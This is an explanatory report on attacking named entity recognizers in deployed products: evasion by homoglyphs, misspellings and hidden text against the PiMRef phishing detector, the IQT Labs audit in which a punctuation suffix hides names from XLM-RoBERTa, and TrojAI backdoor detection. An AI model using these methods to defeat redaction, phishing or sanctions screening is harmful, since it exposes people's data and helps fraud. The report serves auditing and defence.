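# How weaknesses in named entity recognition can be exploited in deployed products, and how audits find them

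## What does a named entity recognizer do, and where can an attacker reach it?

Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and labelling each by type, usually as a person, an organization or a place. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, loosely define a named entity as anything that a proper name can refer to, and add that people commonly extend the term to dates, times and prices. A named entity recognizer, or recognizer for short, is a program that performs this task, usually as part of a larger product. A redaction tool uses one to find personal data to black out, and the phishing detector PiMRef uses one to identify the organization an email's sender claims to represent. If the recognizer misses a name or reports one that isn't there, the product can make a wrong decision. Strangers often write the text that these products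 process, and some of them have a reason to cause such errors.

A named entity recognizer finds where a name starts and stops and decides its type, and both steps involve ambiguity. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, "Washington" is a man born into slavery, a sports team leading a series two games to one, a city that a foreign leader visits, and a government that passes a seatbelt law. Only the neighbouring words distinguish these meanings.

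The stretch of text that a recognizer marks as one entity is a span. Many recognizers find spans indirectly, by giving one label to every token (for the moment, every word or punctuation mark). In the BIOES scheme the first letter of the label gives the token's position: B begins a span, I is inside it, E ends it, S is a span of a single token, and O is outside any span. The rest of the label gives the type. Here is a sentence from the same textbook:

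| Token | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Jane | B-PER | begins a person's name |
| Villanueva | E-PER | ends it |
| of | O | no entity |
| United | B-ORG | begins an organization's name |
| Airlines | I-ORG | inside it |
| Holding | E-ORG | ends it |
| discussed | O | no entity |
| the | O | no entity |
| Chicago | S-LOC | a place name of one token |
| route | O | no entity |
| . | O | no entity |

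Each entity type needs four labels, and all types share the O label, so a recognizer with three types has 13 labels. OpenAI Privacy Filter, a redaction model with eight categories of personal data, has 33 labels, as de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*.

*Meddies-PII* (2026), a paper on removing patients' identities from medical text, describes other recognizers that score whole candidate spans, and some, such as GLiNER, that take a list of the wanted types along with the text. The paper's own model still uses BIOES. According to Jurafsky and Martin, commercial systems often rely on name lists and hand-written rules, with a smaller share of machine learning. A single product may well contain more than one kind of recognizer, each with its own weaknesses.

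### The route from text to decision

Suppose the sentence about Jane Villanueva arrives in a customer's message. A typical product handles it in seven steps.

1. The product receives the text from an email, a web form or a document. Some damage can happen already, for instance when a PDF converter breaks a name across two lines.
2. Normalization converts the text to a standard form. It may turn full-width letters into ordinary ones or delete invisible characters. Products differ in how much of this they do.
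3. A tokenizer splits the text into subwords, the pieces of words that make up a language model's fixed vocabulary. "Chicago" is common enough that it would probably stay whole, while "Villanueva" might become "Villa", "nue" and "va". From here on the subword is the token.
4. The recognizer computes a score for every label at every subword, using the text on both sides.
5. A decoder turns those scores into one consistent series of labels, and the software maps the resulting spans back onto the original words.
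6. Entity matching decides which known person or organization a recognized name refers to. The software gathers similar names from a database and picks one of them, or none. A redaction tool can skip this step, but a bank that checks customers against a sanctions list cannot.
7. The product acts. With a redaction model, as de Bourcy and colleagues point out, the surrounding system decides whether to mask the span, replace it, raise an alert or send the text to a human reviewer.

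The attack surface is every point at which someone outside the product can influence what it does. An attacker who only writes a message directly affects just the first step, but the effects carry through the rest. For example, a homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code. If someone swaps one into "Villanueva", a person reading the message won't notice, but unless normalization replaces it, the tokenizer produces different subwords and the recognizer computes its scores from different numbers.

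A product can fail even when the recognizer makes no mistake. Normalization can change the length of the text, so that the positions of the spans no longer match the original, and a product that doesn't correct for this blacks out the wrong characters. Entity matching can also fail on an unusual spelling of a name that the recognizer marked correctly.

### Why the decoder looks at the whole sentence

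Labels depend on one another. E-PER is valid only after B-PER or I-PER, and *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* (2016) gives the example that I-PER cannot follow B-LOC. A program that chose the highest-scoring label for each token separately would sometimes break these rules.

In an invented example where each name is one token, the recognizer gives "Jane" a probability of 0.50 for B-PER, 0.30 for S-PER and 0.20 for O. "Villanueva" is also a place name, so it gets 0.45 for S-LOC, 0.40 for E-PER and 0.15 for O. The most likely labels for the separate tokens are B-PER and S-LOC, but the scheme doesn't allow that pair because it starts a person's name without ending it. A decoder compares only the allowed pairs. B-PER with E-PER scores highest, at 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, and the next best is S-PER with S-LOC, at 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135. The decoder therefore labels "Jane Villanueva"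 as one person's name, although E-PER was only the second most likely label for "Villanueva".

With 33 labels, a sentence of ten tokens has about 1.5 quadrillion possible label sequences, so checking them one at a time is hopeless. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one cheaply. It goes through the sentence from left to right and stores, for each label j at token t, only the score of the best path that ends there:

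v(t, j) = s(t, j) + max over i of [ v(t−1, i) + a(i, j) ]

Here s(t, j) is the recognizer's score for label j at token t, and a(i, j) is the score for moving from label i to label j. In the example, s(t, j) is the logarithm of the probability, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. An illegal move gets a huge negative score. At the end of the sentence, the algorithm takes the best final score and traces its path backwards. It makes 33 × 33 = 1,089 comparisons per token.

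The values of a(i, j) can be learned in training, as in a conditional random field, a model that learns to score whole label sequences, or set directly by the rules of the labelling scheme. *Constrained Decoding for Computationally Efficient Named Entity Recognition Taggers* (Lester, Pressel and colleagues, 2020) compares the two using the same kind of neural network. On CoNLL-2003, a collection of news stories with hand-marked names, the learned values gave an average F1 (an accuracy measure, explained below) of 91.61 out of 100 and the rules gave 91.44, a statistically insignificant difference. The rules did significantly worse only on the OntoNotes collection, scoring 86.13 against 87.43. The previous label settles 15.9% of the ambiguous tokens in OntoNotes, compared with about 71% in CoNLL-2003.

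So a decoder mostly enforces the grammar of the labels, and the token scores determine which valid sequence wins. Decoding cannot repair a name whose scores are bad enough, and an attack that alters one word can also change the labels of words it left alone. Suppose a change to the surname lowers E-PER from 0.40 to 0.25 and raises S-LOC from 0.45 to 0.60. The score for the whole-name reading falls to 0.125, while S-PER followed by S-LOC rises to 0.18 and wins. "Jane" is now labeled as a complete one-word name and the surname as a place. A redaction tool that removes people and keeps places would leave the surname in the text.

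### Counting the errors

The usual scoring rule comes from the contest for which researchers compiled CoNLL-2003. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, count an entity as correct only if it matches the human annotation exactly. Imagine a short text with five real entities and a recognizer that makes three mistakes:

| Real entity | Recognizer's output | Result |
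|---|---|---|
| Jane Villanueva (person) | Jane Villanueva (person) | correct |
| Chicago (place) | Chicago (place) | correct |
| Denver (place) | Denver (place) | correct |
| Tim Wagner (person) | nothing | one miss |
| United Airlines Holding (organization) | United Airlines (organization) | one miss and one false span |
| none | Route (organization) | one false span |

Precision is the share of the marked spans that are real entities, here 3 of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the real entities that the recognizer finds, also 3 of 5. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is also 0.60. The wrong boundary adds as many errors as the missed name and the invented one together, because the shortened span is false and the full name still counts as missed.

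Removing the invented "Route" raises precision to 3/4 and F1 to about 0.67, but recall stays at 0.60 and Tim Wagner's name is just as exposed as before. For redaction, recall is therefore a more informative measure than F1, though it is still an average over a particular collection of texts. At a recall of 0.98, the recognizer misses two names in a hundred, and an attacker who works out what kind of name it misses can use that kind every time.

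### What an attacker wants, and what access helps

The most obvious goal is to hide an entity, so that a name gets past a redaction tool or a sanctions check. An attacker may also plant a false entity to make a message appear to concern a different company, or to overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms. Changing an entity's type is subtler, as in the example of the surname labeled as a town. Moving an entity's boundary is also subtler. Ending the span one word early can leave a surname visible, and including an extra word can make entity matching fail.

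The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a common vocabulary for such attacks. For predictive models, the class to which recognizers belong, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguish three main kinds:

- Evasion attacks change the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong output. The changed input is an adversarial example, which a person still reads correctly.
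- Poisoning attacks interfere with training, through the data or the model itself.
- Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model.

The rest of this report covers evasion through input text. The most similar attack is backdoor poisoning, in which an attacker trains a model to respond to a trigger string, a short run of characters that changes the output, and later sends text containing it. This requires control of both the training data and the input. But a string that nobody planted can also act as a trigger because of what the model happened to learn, and an attacker who finds one needs to control only the input.

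How easily an attacker finds a weakness depends on access. An attacker who controls only the text can send a message and may learn whether it got through. An attacker with query access can do much better by submitting many variants and comparing the labels, or even the scores, that come back. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though that figure is for machine-learning classifiers in general, not recognizers specifically. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which parts of an input affect the scores most.

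NIST calls an attack black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, white-box when the attacker has full knowledge, and gray-box for the range in between. Gray-box is probably the realistic case for many products. For example, anyone can download OpenAI Privacy Filter with its weights, but an outsider may not know how a company has retrained it or which normalization runs before it. Keeping the model secret is weak protection, because an attacker can build a substitute, find inputs that defeat it, and try them on the real target. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers evaded the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint in roughly this way.

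Some of this is harder with text than with images. An attacker can shift a pixel's colour imperceptibly and use optimization directly to choose the shift. Text is made of discrete characters, so the attacker has to swap whole characters or words while keeping the sentence's meaning for a human reader.

Real attackers often don't use optimization. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

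### Attacks and ordinary errors

A bad scanner also blurs text. NIST's taxonomy sensibly leaves out plain inaccuracy, since an attack needs a person who changes the input on purpose. But intent doesn't affect the computation, so a name broken across two lines gives the same subwords and scores whether a PDF converter or a fraudster put the break there. De Bourcy and colleagues list uncommon names, initials and messy layout among their model's ordinary failures, and their adversarial tests also include initials and broken layout.

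A recognizer's error rate can be very high even when nobody is attacking it. In the comparison by Lester and colleagues, the conditional random field recognizer that averaged 91.61 on news stories averaged 40.33 on WNUT-17, a collection of noisy text from internet users that focuses on new and emerging names. The two collections also differ in their training data and entity types, so unusual names may not explain the whole gap, but they probably explain a substantial part of it.

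The practical difference between accidental failures and attacks is how often the bad input arrives. A weakness that affects one ordinary message in 100,000 barely changes average accuracy, and a company could reasonably give it low priority. An attacker who discovers the same weakness can trigger it in every message, and will look for another once the company fixes it. Because the same weakness can cause both kinds of failure, auditors can use evidence of one to find the other. Complaints about missed names can point to inputs that an attacker could exploit, and a string found in a deliberate search for attacks may also occur in the names of real people, which the product has been missing all along.

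## Which products rely on entity recognition, and what does an error let an attacker do?

The harm from a missed or invented name depends on what the product does with the recognizer's output. The table compares four common uses.

| Product | Effect of a missed entity | Effect of an invented entity | Who gains from a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction tool | A name or address stays readable | The tool blacks out harmless text | Anyone who wants to identify the person or get the data out |
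| Phishing detector | The detector has no claimed sender to check and lets the email through | A genuine email triggers an alert | The phisher |
| Content moderation | A post promoting a banned group stays up | The platform removes a lawful post | The group and its supporters |
| Sanctions screening | A payment to a sanctioned party goes through | The bank holds up an innocent customer's payment | The sanctioned party |

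The person who benefits from an error can't always cause it. A phisher chooses every character of the phishing email, but the text that goes through a redaction tool usually comes from patients, customers or clerks who don't want to expose anyone. Most of the names the tool misses are therefore probably accidents. An attack on redaction requires a writer who wants the data to get through, such as an employee who sends a customer list through a filter on outgoing messages.

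Attackers have a harder time exploiting errors in which the system detects an entity that isn't there. For example, they can't edit other people's posts to get them removed. The most plausible use is to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. An organization that has to release a document might also welcome a redaction tool that blacks out too much.

### Sanctions screening and the matching step

OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* explains that screening software may have only a name and perhaps a country to work with. OpenSanctions, which runs an open database of sanctioned people and companies, gives the example of a man listed in different records as "Mohammed Al-Fulan", "Mo Alfolan" and "Mike Fuller". Looser matching catches more of these variants but also raises more false alarms. Researchers at the Federal Reserve have tested whether large language models offer a better trade-off.

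A bank needs a recognizer to find names in free text, such as a payment message or a news story. A customer's name is usually stored in its own database field, so the software can go straight to entity matching. Two penalties show that matching can fail even when no recognizer is involved.

In February 2023, Bank of Scotland processed 24 payments, worth £77,383.39 in total, to or from one personal current account. Its automated screening had missed a spelling variation of a sanctioned person's name, according to *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) from the UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI). OFSI's notice *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) treats the payments as breaches of the Russia sanctions. OFSI imposed a £160,000 penalty.

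Apple's case involved an even smaller difference in a name. In February 2015 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put a Slovenian software company, SIS d.o.o., on its sanctions list. Apple checked its app developers against the list the same day but missed SIS. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple said its screening tool did not match "SIS DOO" in its records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. The address was the same in both. Apple also had the full name of the owner, who was also sanctioned, but it screened only people recorded as "developers", and the owner was an "account administrator". Apple took two years to notice, made 47 payments associated with the blocked apps, and settled for $466,912.

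"D.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd", and neither regulator describes the spelling as a deliberate attempt to evade screening. But a sanctioned customer who learned that full stops or a variant spelling defeated the screening could have used the same weakness on purpose.

### Three incidents on Facebook

Content moderation is harder to study because outsiders usually see only which posts disappear. *AI Evaluation Authorities* (Chadda, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) links three cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, to entity recognition on Facebook. The cases help to motivate the paper's main proposal, a shared testing service called an Evaluation Authority. The authors inferred the cause from outside and label it "speculated". They acknowledge that nobody can locate the faults without inside knowledge of the systems at Meta, which owns Facebook.

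In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook blocked users from posting articles from certain outlets, including The Atlantic and The Times of Israel (Incident 317; Business Insider, *Facebook is wrongly blocking news articles about the coronavirus pandemic*, 2020). Chadda and colleagues suggest that Facebook's software failed to identify well-known news sources correctly. Facebook first blamed a bug in an anti-spam system, then an automated system that removes links to abusive websites (The Japan Times, 2020). Such a system could work from web addresses alone, so Facebook's explanation makes an entity recognition failure less likely.

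In January 2021, Facebook removed comments that mentioned Plymouth Hoe, a seafront landmark in the English city of Plymouth, and temporarily barred some users from commenting, apparently because "hoe" is also a misogynistic insult (Incident 363). Chadda and colleagues suggest that either the recognizer failed to identify the landmark or a keyword detector wrongly overruled the recognizer. A keyword filter with no recognizer would have produced the same result. Facebook apologised without giving a cause (The Guardian, *Facebook apologises for flagging Plymouth Hoe as offensive term*, 2021). One resident started to write "Oe" instead, and people who mean the insult could use the same respelling as an evasion attack.

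Incident 392 is the most serious of the three. Ayad, Harrasy and Abdullah A (2022), in *Under-Moderated, Unhinged and Ubiquitous*, tracked support for the Islamic State and the Somali armed group al-Shabaab on Facebook for two years. They found 30 public pages and 445 profiles that shared the groups' material in Somali, Kiswahili and Arabic. The pages' 850 videos drew about 450,000 views. Chadda and colleagues take the failure to flag such posts as a sign that the software did not resolve the groups' names.

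Much of this material was video, though, and a text recognizer doesn't read a logo on a screen. One page shared four official al-Shabaab videos within three weeks, all with the group's branding, and they stayed up for months. Ayad and colleagues mainly blame gaps in moderators' languages and expertise. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Facebook's AI-Supported Moderation Failed to Classify Terrorist Content in East African Languages*, has automatic labels that class the failure as unintentional. That fits the openly branded videos, but some Islamic State supporters were deliberately evading moderation by putting Netflix and Amazon Prime logos on their videos.

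In a fourth case, Meta hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results in May 2021, when people were using it widely to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. BSR, a consultancy that reviewed Meta's conduct with access to its staff and internal data, found that a worker in Meta's outsourced services had added the hashtag to a block list while copying terms from an updated US Treasury sanctions list. The list included the Al Aqsa Brigade, so an outsider without BSR's access could reasonably have concluded that entity matching had confused the mosque with the brigade.

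The three Facebook incidents are therefore good evidence of what confusion about names does to users, and weak evidence that a recognizer caused it.

### How PiMRef checks a sender's identity

The phishing detector PiMRef can be examined in much more detail, because its developers published the design and attacked each step separately. Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *PiMRef*, built it to catch people who send email from their own domain while claiming to be someone else. Standard email authentication doesn't stop them, because it checks whether a server may send mail for a domain, and the phisher controls the domain. Liu and colleagues found that 90% of the emails in PhishPot, an open collection of phishing emails, fit this pattern, while 10% forged the sender's address.

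One of their examples is an invitation that appears to come from ACM CCS, a computer security conference, but was sent from an address at ccs.xyz. PiMRef handles it in five steps.

1. It renders the email and any common attachments as a PDF and reads the pages with optical character recognition (OCR), which converts a picture of text into text.
2. A recognizer marks the identity that the sender claims, here "ACM CCS 2026". It also marks phrases that ask the reader to do something, such as clicking a link.
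3. A second model converts the claimed name into a list of numbers and compares it with those of known identities. A similarity of at least 0.83 counts as a match. The initial knowledge base links 3,650 identities to 4,536 official email domains.
4. PiMRef compares the sender's domain with the official domains of the matched identity.
5. It raises an alert if the sender's domain belongs to none of the claimed identities and the email also asks for some action.

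The recognizer is a version of BERT, a widely used language model, with about 340 million parameters. Liu and colleagues labelled 2,086 emails by hand, trained the recognizer on 1,701 of them and kept 385 for testing.

Requiring that an email ask for action keeps false alarms down. Without this condition, PiMRef would catch about one percentage point more of the phishing emails in the main test, but it would wrongly flag 13.79% of legitimate emails instead of 1.19%. When a sender claims to be a colleague or the personnel department without naming an organization, PiMRef checks whether the sender and the recipient share a domain. Without this check, it would catch 64.90% of phishing emails instead of 91.18%.

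With both rules in place, PiMRef caught 1,872 of 2,053 phishing emails in the main test and wrongly flagged 25 of 2,103 legitimate ones. (The paper's abstract gives a lower false alarm rate, 0.81%.) Liu and colleagues also had a language model write 14,672 phishing emails, each tailored to a real researcher's public profile. PiMRef caught 86.41% of these, while SpamAssassin, a common rule-based filter, caught 0.15%. PiMRef also caught 80.51% of 1,868 real phishing emails from a university's spam feed. Another filter had already flagged every message in that feed, so the result may not hold for phishing that gets past such filters.

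Many false alarms had little to do with the recognizer. In a larger test on 90,155 legitimate emails, PiMRef flagged 250, typically because an organization sent its mail from another company's domain. A Wall Street Journal newsletter, for example, came from dowjones.com, the domain of the newspaper's parent company. Ten senders accounted for 216 of the 250 alerts, so a short list of approved addresses would remove most of them.

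An invented identity can cause a false alarm, but it could also suppress a true one. The alert rule requires the sender's domain to match only one of the claimed identities, so a second, spurious identity that matches would cancel the alert. Liu and colleagues did not include this in their attack tests.

### Attacks on each step

An attacker can target the first step by inserting characters or text that the reader can't see. This can break up a name in the email's underlying code without changing how the email looks. Liu and colleagues tried zero-width characters, hidden page elements and white text on a white background, and report a success rate of 0%. They define that figure the wrong way round in one caption, but state clearly in the text that the hidden material did not affect the rendered email. The defence works because OCR reads only what appears on the page. A visible misspelling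 therefore still reaches the recognizer.

The recognizer also performed almost as well after Liu and colleagues inserted extra words before the claimed identity, misspelled the identity, and reworded the phrases that ask for action. It found 87% to 94% of the targets after these changes, compared with 89% to 94% before. The largest drop was about two percentage points, and the rate rose by one point with two kinds of misspelling. Training probably helped, because Liu and colleagues had deliberately included misspelled identities in the data.

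The matching step did much worse. The researchers misspelled the names in the knowledge base and counted how often a model still matched each one to the original. They compared an ordinary BERT model with CharacterBERT, which builds up each word from its characters. Both matched 100% of the names before the changes. The table's last two columns multiply the recognizer's rate by each matcher's rate to estimate how often a misspelled name is both recognized and matched to the original.

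| Change to the name | Recognizer finds it | BERT matches it | CharacterBERT matches it | Both steps work, with BERT | Both steps work, with CharacterBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a character | 92% | 22% | 73% | 20% | 67% |
| Replace a character | 94% | 22% | 75% | 21% | 71% |
| Switch characters | 91% | 15% | 85% | 14% | 77% |
| Repeat a character | 92% | 20% | 92% | 18% | 85% |

The combined rates are only rough estimates, since the recognizer test used 385 emails and the matching test used the 4,536 entries in the knowledge base. An email may also give the sender's name in several places, and a single correct spelling could be enough for a match. Still, the comparison shows that the weakness is in the matching step. When someone deletes a character, a perfect recognizer would raise the combined rate with BERT from 20% to just 22%, while replacing the matcher with CharacterBERT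 raises it to 67%. A company that tested only the recognizer would find almost nothing wrong with this product.

The two steps differ so much because the recognizer only finds the sender's name, which the surrounding text can reveal even when the name is misspelled, while the matcher has to identify whose name it is from the name alone. BERT reads subwords, so a typo in "PayPal" can change most of its input. CharacterBERT reads individual letters, so it still receives the ones the typo didn't change. Its training also penalizes it when a misspelled name produces a different ranking of the candidates than the correct spelling does.

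Counting changed letters would be a simpler defence, but it ignores meaning. Liu and colleagues point out that "payppall" and "payday" are about equally far from "paypal", although only the first is a typo. CharacterBERT is the better choice, but it still failed on 27% of the names with a deleted character.

All these attacks assume that the attacker cannot see the model's weights. Liu and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that the weights are confidential once PiMRef is deployed, but they have also published the model checkpoints. The recognizer's good results are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform under a white-box attack on a company that runs the published version.

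### Emails that claim no clear identity

PiMRef needs a claim that it can check. If the sender makes no clear claim, the recognizer has nothing to mark, the matcher has nothing to look up, and PiMRef raises no alert. Liu and colleagues found examples among the phishing emails that PiMRef missed. They also mention abbreviations, such as "KP" for the US healthcare company Kaiser Permanente. Such emails can get through even when the recognizer makes no mistake, so better recognition would not solve the problem.

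Their definition of the problem excludes some of these emails. They design for emails that claim an identity and make a specific request, and they treat a message like "Hi, are you available?" as trivial because it does neither. They argue that vagueness makes an attacker less credible, since a reader has less reason to trust an unnamed sender. That is plausible for a request to log in to a bank account, but less convincing for an opening message meant only to get a reply, and the paper doesn't measure how often people respond to vague emails.

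As a remedy, PiMRef proposes treating a missing or very ambiguous identity as a mild warning sign and passing it on to other filters or to the user, but it leaves this idea to future work. The idea seems sensible, although many ordinary emails also don't clearly state who sent them, so flagging every one would produce too many false alarms.

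## How did an audit of RoBERTa find characters that hide names?

Unlike PiMRef's developers, who tested their own product, a team at IQT Labs tested a model built by Facebook that anyone could download. IQT Labs belongs to IQT, a non-profit investor that works for the US national security community. Its 2022 audit examined RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, along with XLM-RoBERTa, a version trained on text in about 100 languages. Chadda and colleagues report that people downloaded four variants of these models about 27.2 million times in one month of 2023. The auditors wanted to know whether a recognizer built on RoBERTa was biased against foreign names. They found a three-character string that makes the recognizer miss names of almost any origin.

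RoBERTa is a general-purpose language model that developers have to train further on labelled examples before it can do a particular job, such as finding names, so the auditors had to assume a use for it. In *Interrogating RoBERTa*, an interview with the auditors, Fischer describes their scenario, in which someone wants a list of everyone named in a pile of documents. The tool would be biased if it reliably found common English names but missed Russian or Arabic ones.

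### Thirteen novels with the names changed

Calix, Ben-Joseph and their colleagues describe their audit of an XLM-RoBERTa recognizer in *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models*. They started with 13 classic novels in English, including *The Great Gatsby* and *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, in which annotators had already marked every mention of a character. They randomly replaced the characters' names with names from one language, ran the recognizer on the altered text, and measured its recall. They repeated this with names from other languages, using English names as the control.

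This is a good design because the sentences around the names stay the same, so a difference in recall must come from the names. The team also knows where it put each name, so it already has an answer key.

The test is fairly narrow, though. In Fischer's example, Anne of Green Gables could become Анастасия, Ольга or Сергей, which put Cyrillic words in English prose. English documents usually spell Russian names in Latin letters, and a change of alphabet could make a name easier or harder to spot. Сергей (Sergei) is also a man's name, so the pronouns around it would no longer fit. A recognizer could pass this test and still do badly on a document written in Russian.

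### The four-fifths rule

To decide what counted as bias, the team borrowed a rule from US employment law. If an employer selects one group of applicants at less than four fifths of the rate for the most successful group, regulators generally treat the gap as evidence of discrimination. Calix and Ben-Joseph used recall in place of the selection rate:

bias ratio = recall for names from the language ÷ recall for English names

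If recall is 0.90 for English names, the rule flags any language with recall below 0.72, which is 80% of the English figure. A language with a recall of 0.70, for example, has a ratio of 0.78. The team also looked for languages with recall 20% higher than English, but that is impossible when English recall is above 0.83, because recall can't exceed 1.

Calix and Ben-Joseph chose the demanding four-fifths rule because some earlier studies had treated tiny differences as bias even when they fell within the margin of error. The complaint is fair, but the rule doesn't really address it, because it checks whether a gap is large and only a significance test would check whether it is real. If a recognizer finds 900 of 1,000 English names and 850 of 1,000 Finnish ones, the standard error of the difference is about 0.015, so the gap of 0.05 is very unlikely to be chance, even if repeated names in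 a novel make the true uncertainty somewhat larger. Yet the ratio of the two rates is 0.94, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8, so Finnish passes.

A more serious problem for redaction is that the rule compares the names the recognizer finds, while the harm comes from the names it misses. The table shows the worst result that would still pass at each of three levels of English recall.

| English recall | Lowest recall that passes | English names missed per 1,000 | Other names missed per 1,000 | Times as many misses |
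|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 200 | 360 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 100 | 280 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.792 | 10 | 208 | 20.8 |

So the rule becomes more lenient as the recognizer gets better. With an excellent recognizer, people from one language group could be about twenty times as likely to have their names exposed, and the audit would report no bias. Comparing the miss rates would catch this.

The rule also doesn't measure overall performance, so a recognizer that misses half of everybody's names passes. Because the rule uses average recall, a recognizer can also pass while always missing a particular name.

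### From one language to any name

The team began with widely spoken languages such as Russian and Arabic, then tried less common ones such as Finnish, Icelandic and Amis, spoken on the east coast of Taiwan. Recall varied a little, but none of these languages crossed the threshold. Calix told Fischer that this was frustrating because the team had expected the model to be biased.

After testing names from more than a dozen languages, the team tried names from Saisiyat, the language of a small community in northern Taiwan. The model failed only on the Saisiyat names, where its recall was below four fifths of its recall on English names.

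The Saisiyat names in the audit contained unusual combinations of characters, including a run of three punctuation marks. Calix and Ben-Joseph suspected that this run appeared rarely or never in XLM-RoBERTa's training data, and that the model could therefore get little information from a word that contained it. A lack of Saisiyat in the training data probably isn't enough to explain the failure, since Amis passed and is unlikely to have been well represented either.

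They tested the idea by adding the three characters to the end of names from the other languages. Recall fell for every language, and Calix and Ben-Joseph call the drop significant for most. Recall rose when they instead added "son", which the model would have seen in surnames such as Robertson, Peterson and Anderson. In Fischer's example, the recognizer found the Spanish name Sofía more reliably as "Sofíason".

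The bias test had found a failure that affected people with Saisiyat names. It became a security finding when the team isolated a part of the name that caused the failure, because anyone could then cause the same failure in any name by typing three characters. Calix suggested to Fischer that someone posting on social media could add rare characters to sensitive words. A human reader would notice some stray punctuation but still know who the post was about, so the altered text is an adversarial example.

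The two experiments show that the spelling of a name affects whether this recognizer finds it, since the surrounding sentence didn't change. They are weaker evidence that rarity is the reason. Each of the three punctuation marks is very common by itself, so if the tokenizer splits them up, the subwords are common and only their sequence is rare. The suffix is also all punctuation, which may lead the model to predict that the name has ended or that the word isn't a name. Adding a rare string of letters to some names and a common punctuation mark to others would help separate these explanations.

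The letters "son" probably make a word look more like a name because they so often end a surname. Frequency alone doesn't seem to explain the effect, since "ing" is also common and it would be surprising if it made a word look more like a name. Fischer's account tends to support this explanation, as the recognizer seemed to respond to groups of letters that it had learned to associate with names.

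Part of the drop might also come from how the results were scored. If a recognizer marks "Sofía" but not the punctuation attached to it, a strict scorer counts a miss, even though a redaction tool would still black out the name.

### What could be done about it

Calix and Ben-Joseph propose adding "son" to every name as a remedy for bias, so that foreign names do as well as English ones. They imagine a college using this with software that includes a recognizer and ranks applicants. In the experiment, annotators had already marked the names, but in ordinary, unmarked documents the software would have to find the names before it could add the suffix. Adding it could work only where a form supplies the name separately, and then the software could search the text for that name instead.

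A more practical defence against the attack is to remove odd punctuation from the ends of words. But punctuation is part of many real names, such as O'Brien, and careless cleaning would damage the Saisiyat names that exposed the problem. A product could avoid this by running the recognizer on a cleaned copy and then mapping the names it finds back onto the original text. Training the recognizer on more names with unusual spellings would probably help too, and could reduce the bias as well as make the attack less effective.

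The team also turned its test into an open-source program, Daisy Bell, which scans downloadable models for similar weaknesses. It is named after the song that the computer HAL sings in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### The same suffix in a different task

Calix and Ben-Joseph then tested whether the suffix affected only the recognizer. They asked a model similar to RoBERTa-base, the smaller English version, to fill in the missing word in "[name] is carefully holding a ___", using the same names as before. The model might complete the sentence with "baby" or "chainsaw".

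Completions are hard to compare directly, so the team used a second model to score the sentiment of each finished sentence from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). Without the suffix, the score was negative for only a few languages, such as Armenian, Azerbaijani, Korean and Arabic. With the suffix, it was negative for almost all the languages tested, though not for Indonesian.

IQT Labs (2022) lists a tendency to assign negative sentiment to rare names among the main findings in the announcement of its full audit report. Calix and Ben-Joseph ask whether a rare name could send someone's job application to the bottom of the pile.

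That is a reasonable worry, but this experiment can't settle it. The second model read the whole sentence, including the name and the suffix, so the lower scores could come from the words that the first model chose, from how the second model scored the name itself, or from both. Calix and Ben-Joseph point out that "Satan is carefully holding a baby" gets a very negative score because of the name. Two of the suffix's characters also form an emoticon for an unimpressed face, which a sentiment model may well have learned is mildly negative. Scoring the completed sentences again with every name replaced by the same neutral one would show how much the choice of words contributed.

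The result suggests that the suffix can disturb more than one kind of model, but it is not further evidence that the suffix hides names.

### Nobody planted this weakness

By NIST's definitions, adding the suffix to a name is an evasion attack. IQT Labs calls the suffix a "backdoor" and used the word in the title of the paper it presented at a cybersecurity workshop in December 2022. But a backdoor in NIST's sense requires interference with a model's training, and there is no sign that anyone interfered with XLM-RoBERTa's. Calix also described the suffix to Fischer as "a kind of poisoning", but adding characters to a name does not change the model.

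Recognizers with deliberately planted backdoors are a useful comparison. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to find ways of detecting such models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls a planted backdoor a "trojan". The programme's testers trained 19,264 models of many kinds, including 960 for named entity recognition, and put trojans in about half of the total.

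The testers planted a trojan in a model by adding a trigger to some of its training examples and changing their correct answers. A model trained this way behaves normally until the trigger appears. Research teams then wrote detectors, programs that examine a model and estimate how likely it is to contain a trojan. The teams had to submit their detectors to NIST, which ran them on models the teams had never seen.

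Reese and colleagues analyzed 16 detectors, from two teams, that had done well enough on a test set of 384 recognizers to be included. Their average ROC-AUC was 0.896, which means that a detector given one model with a trojan and one without would score the first higher about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This average somewhat overstates how well detectors did overall, because it leaves out the ones that did worse.

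Even these detectors caught only 47% of the recognizers trojaned with one particular single-word trigger, although they judged about 90% of the other recognizers correctly. Their accuracy was 78% on models with character triggers, which are the most similar to IQT's suffix, and about 86% on the rest.

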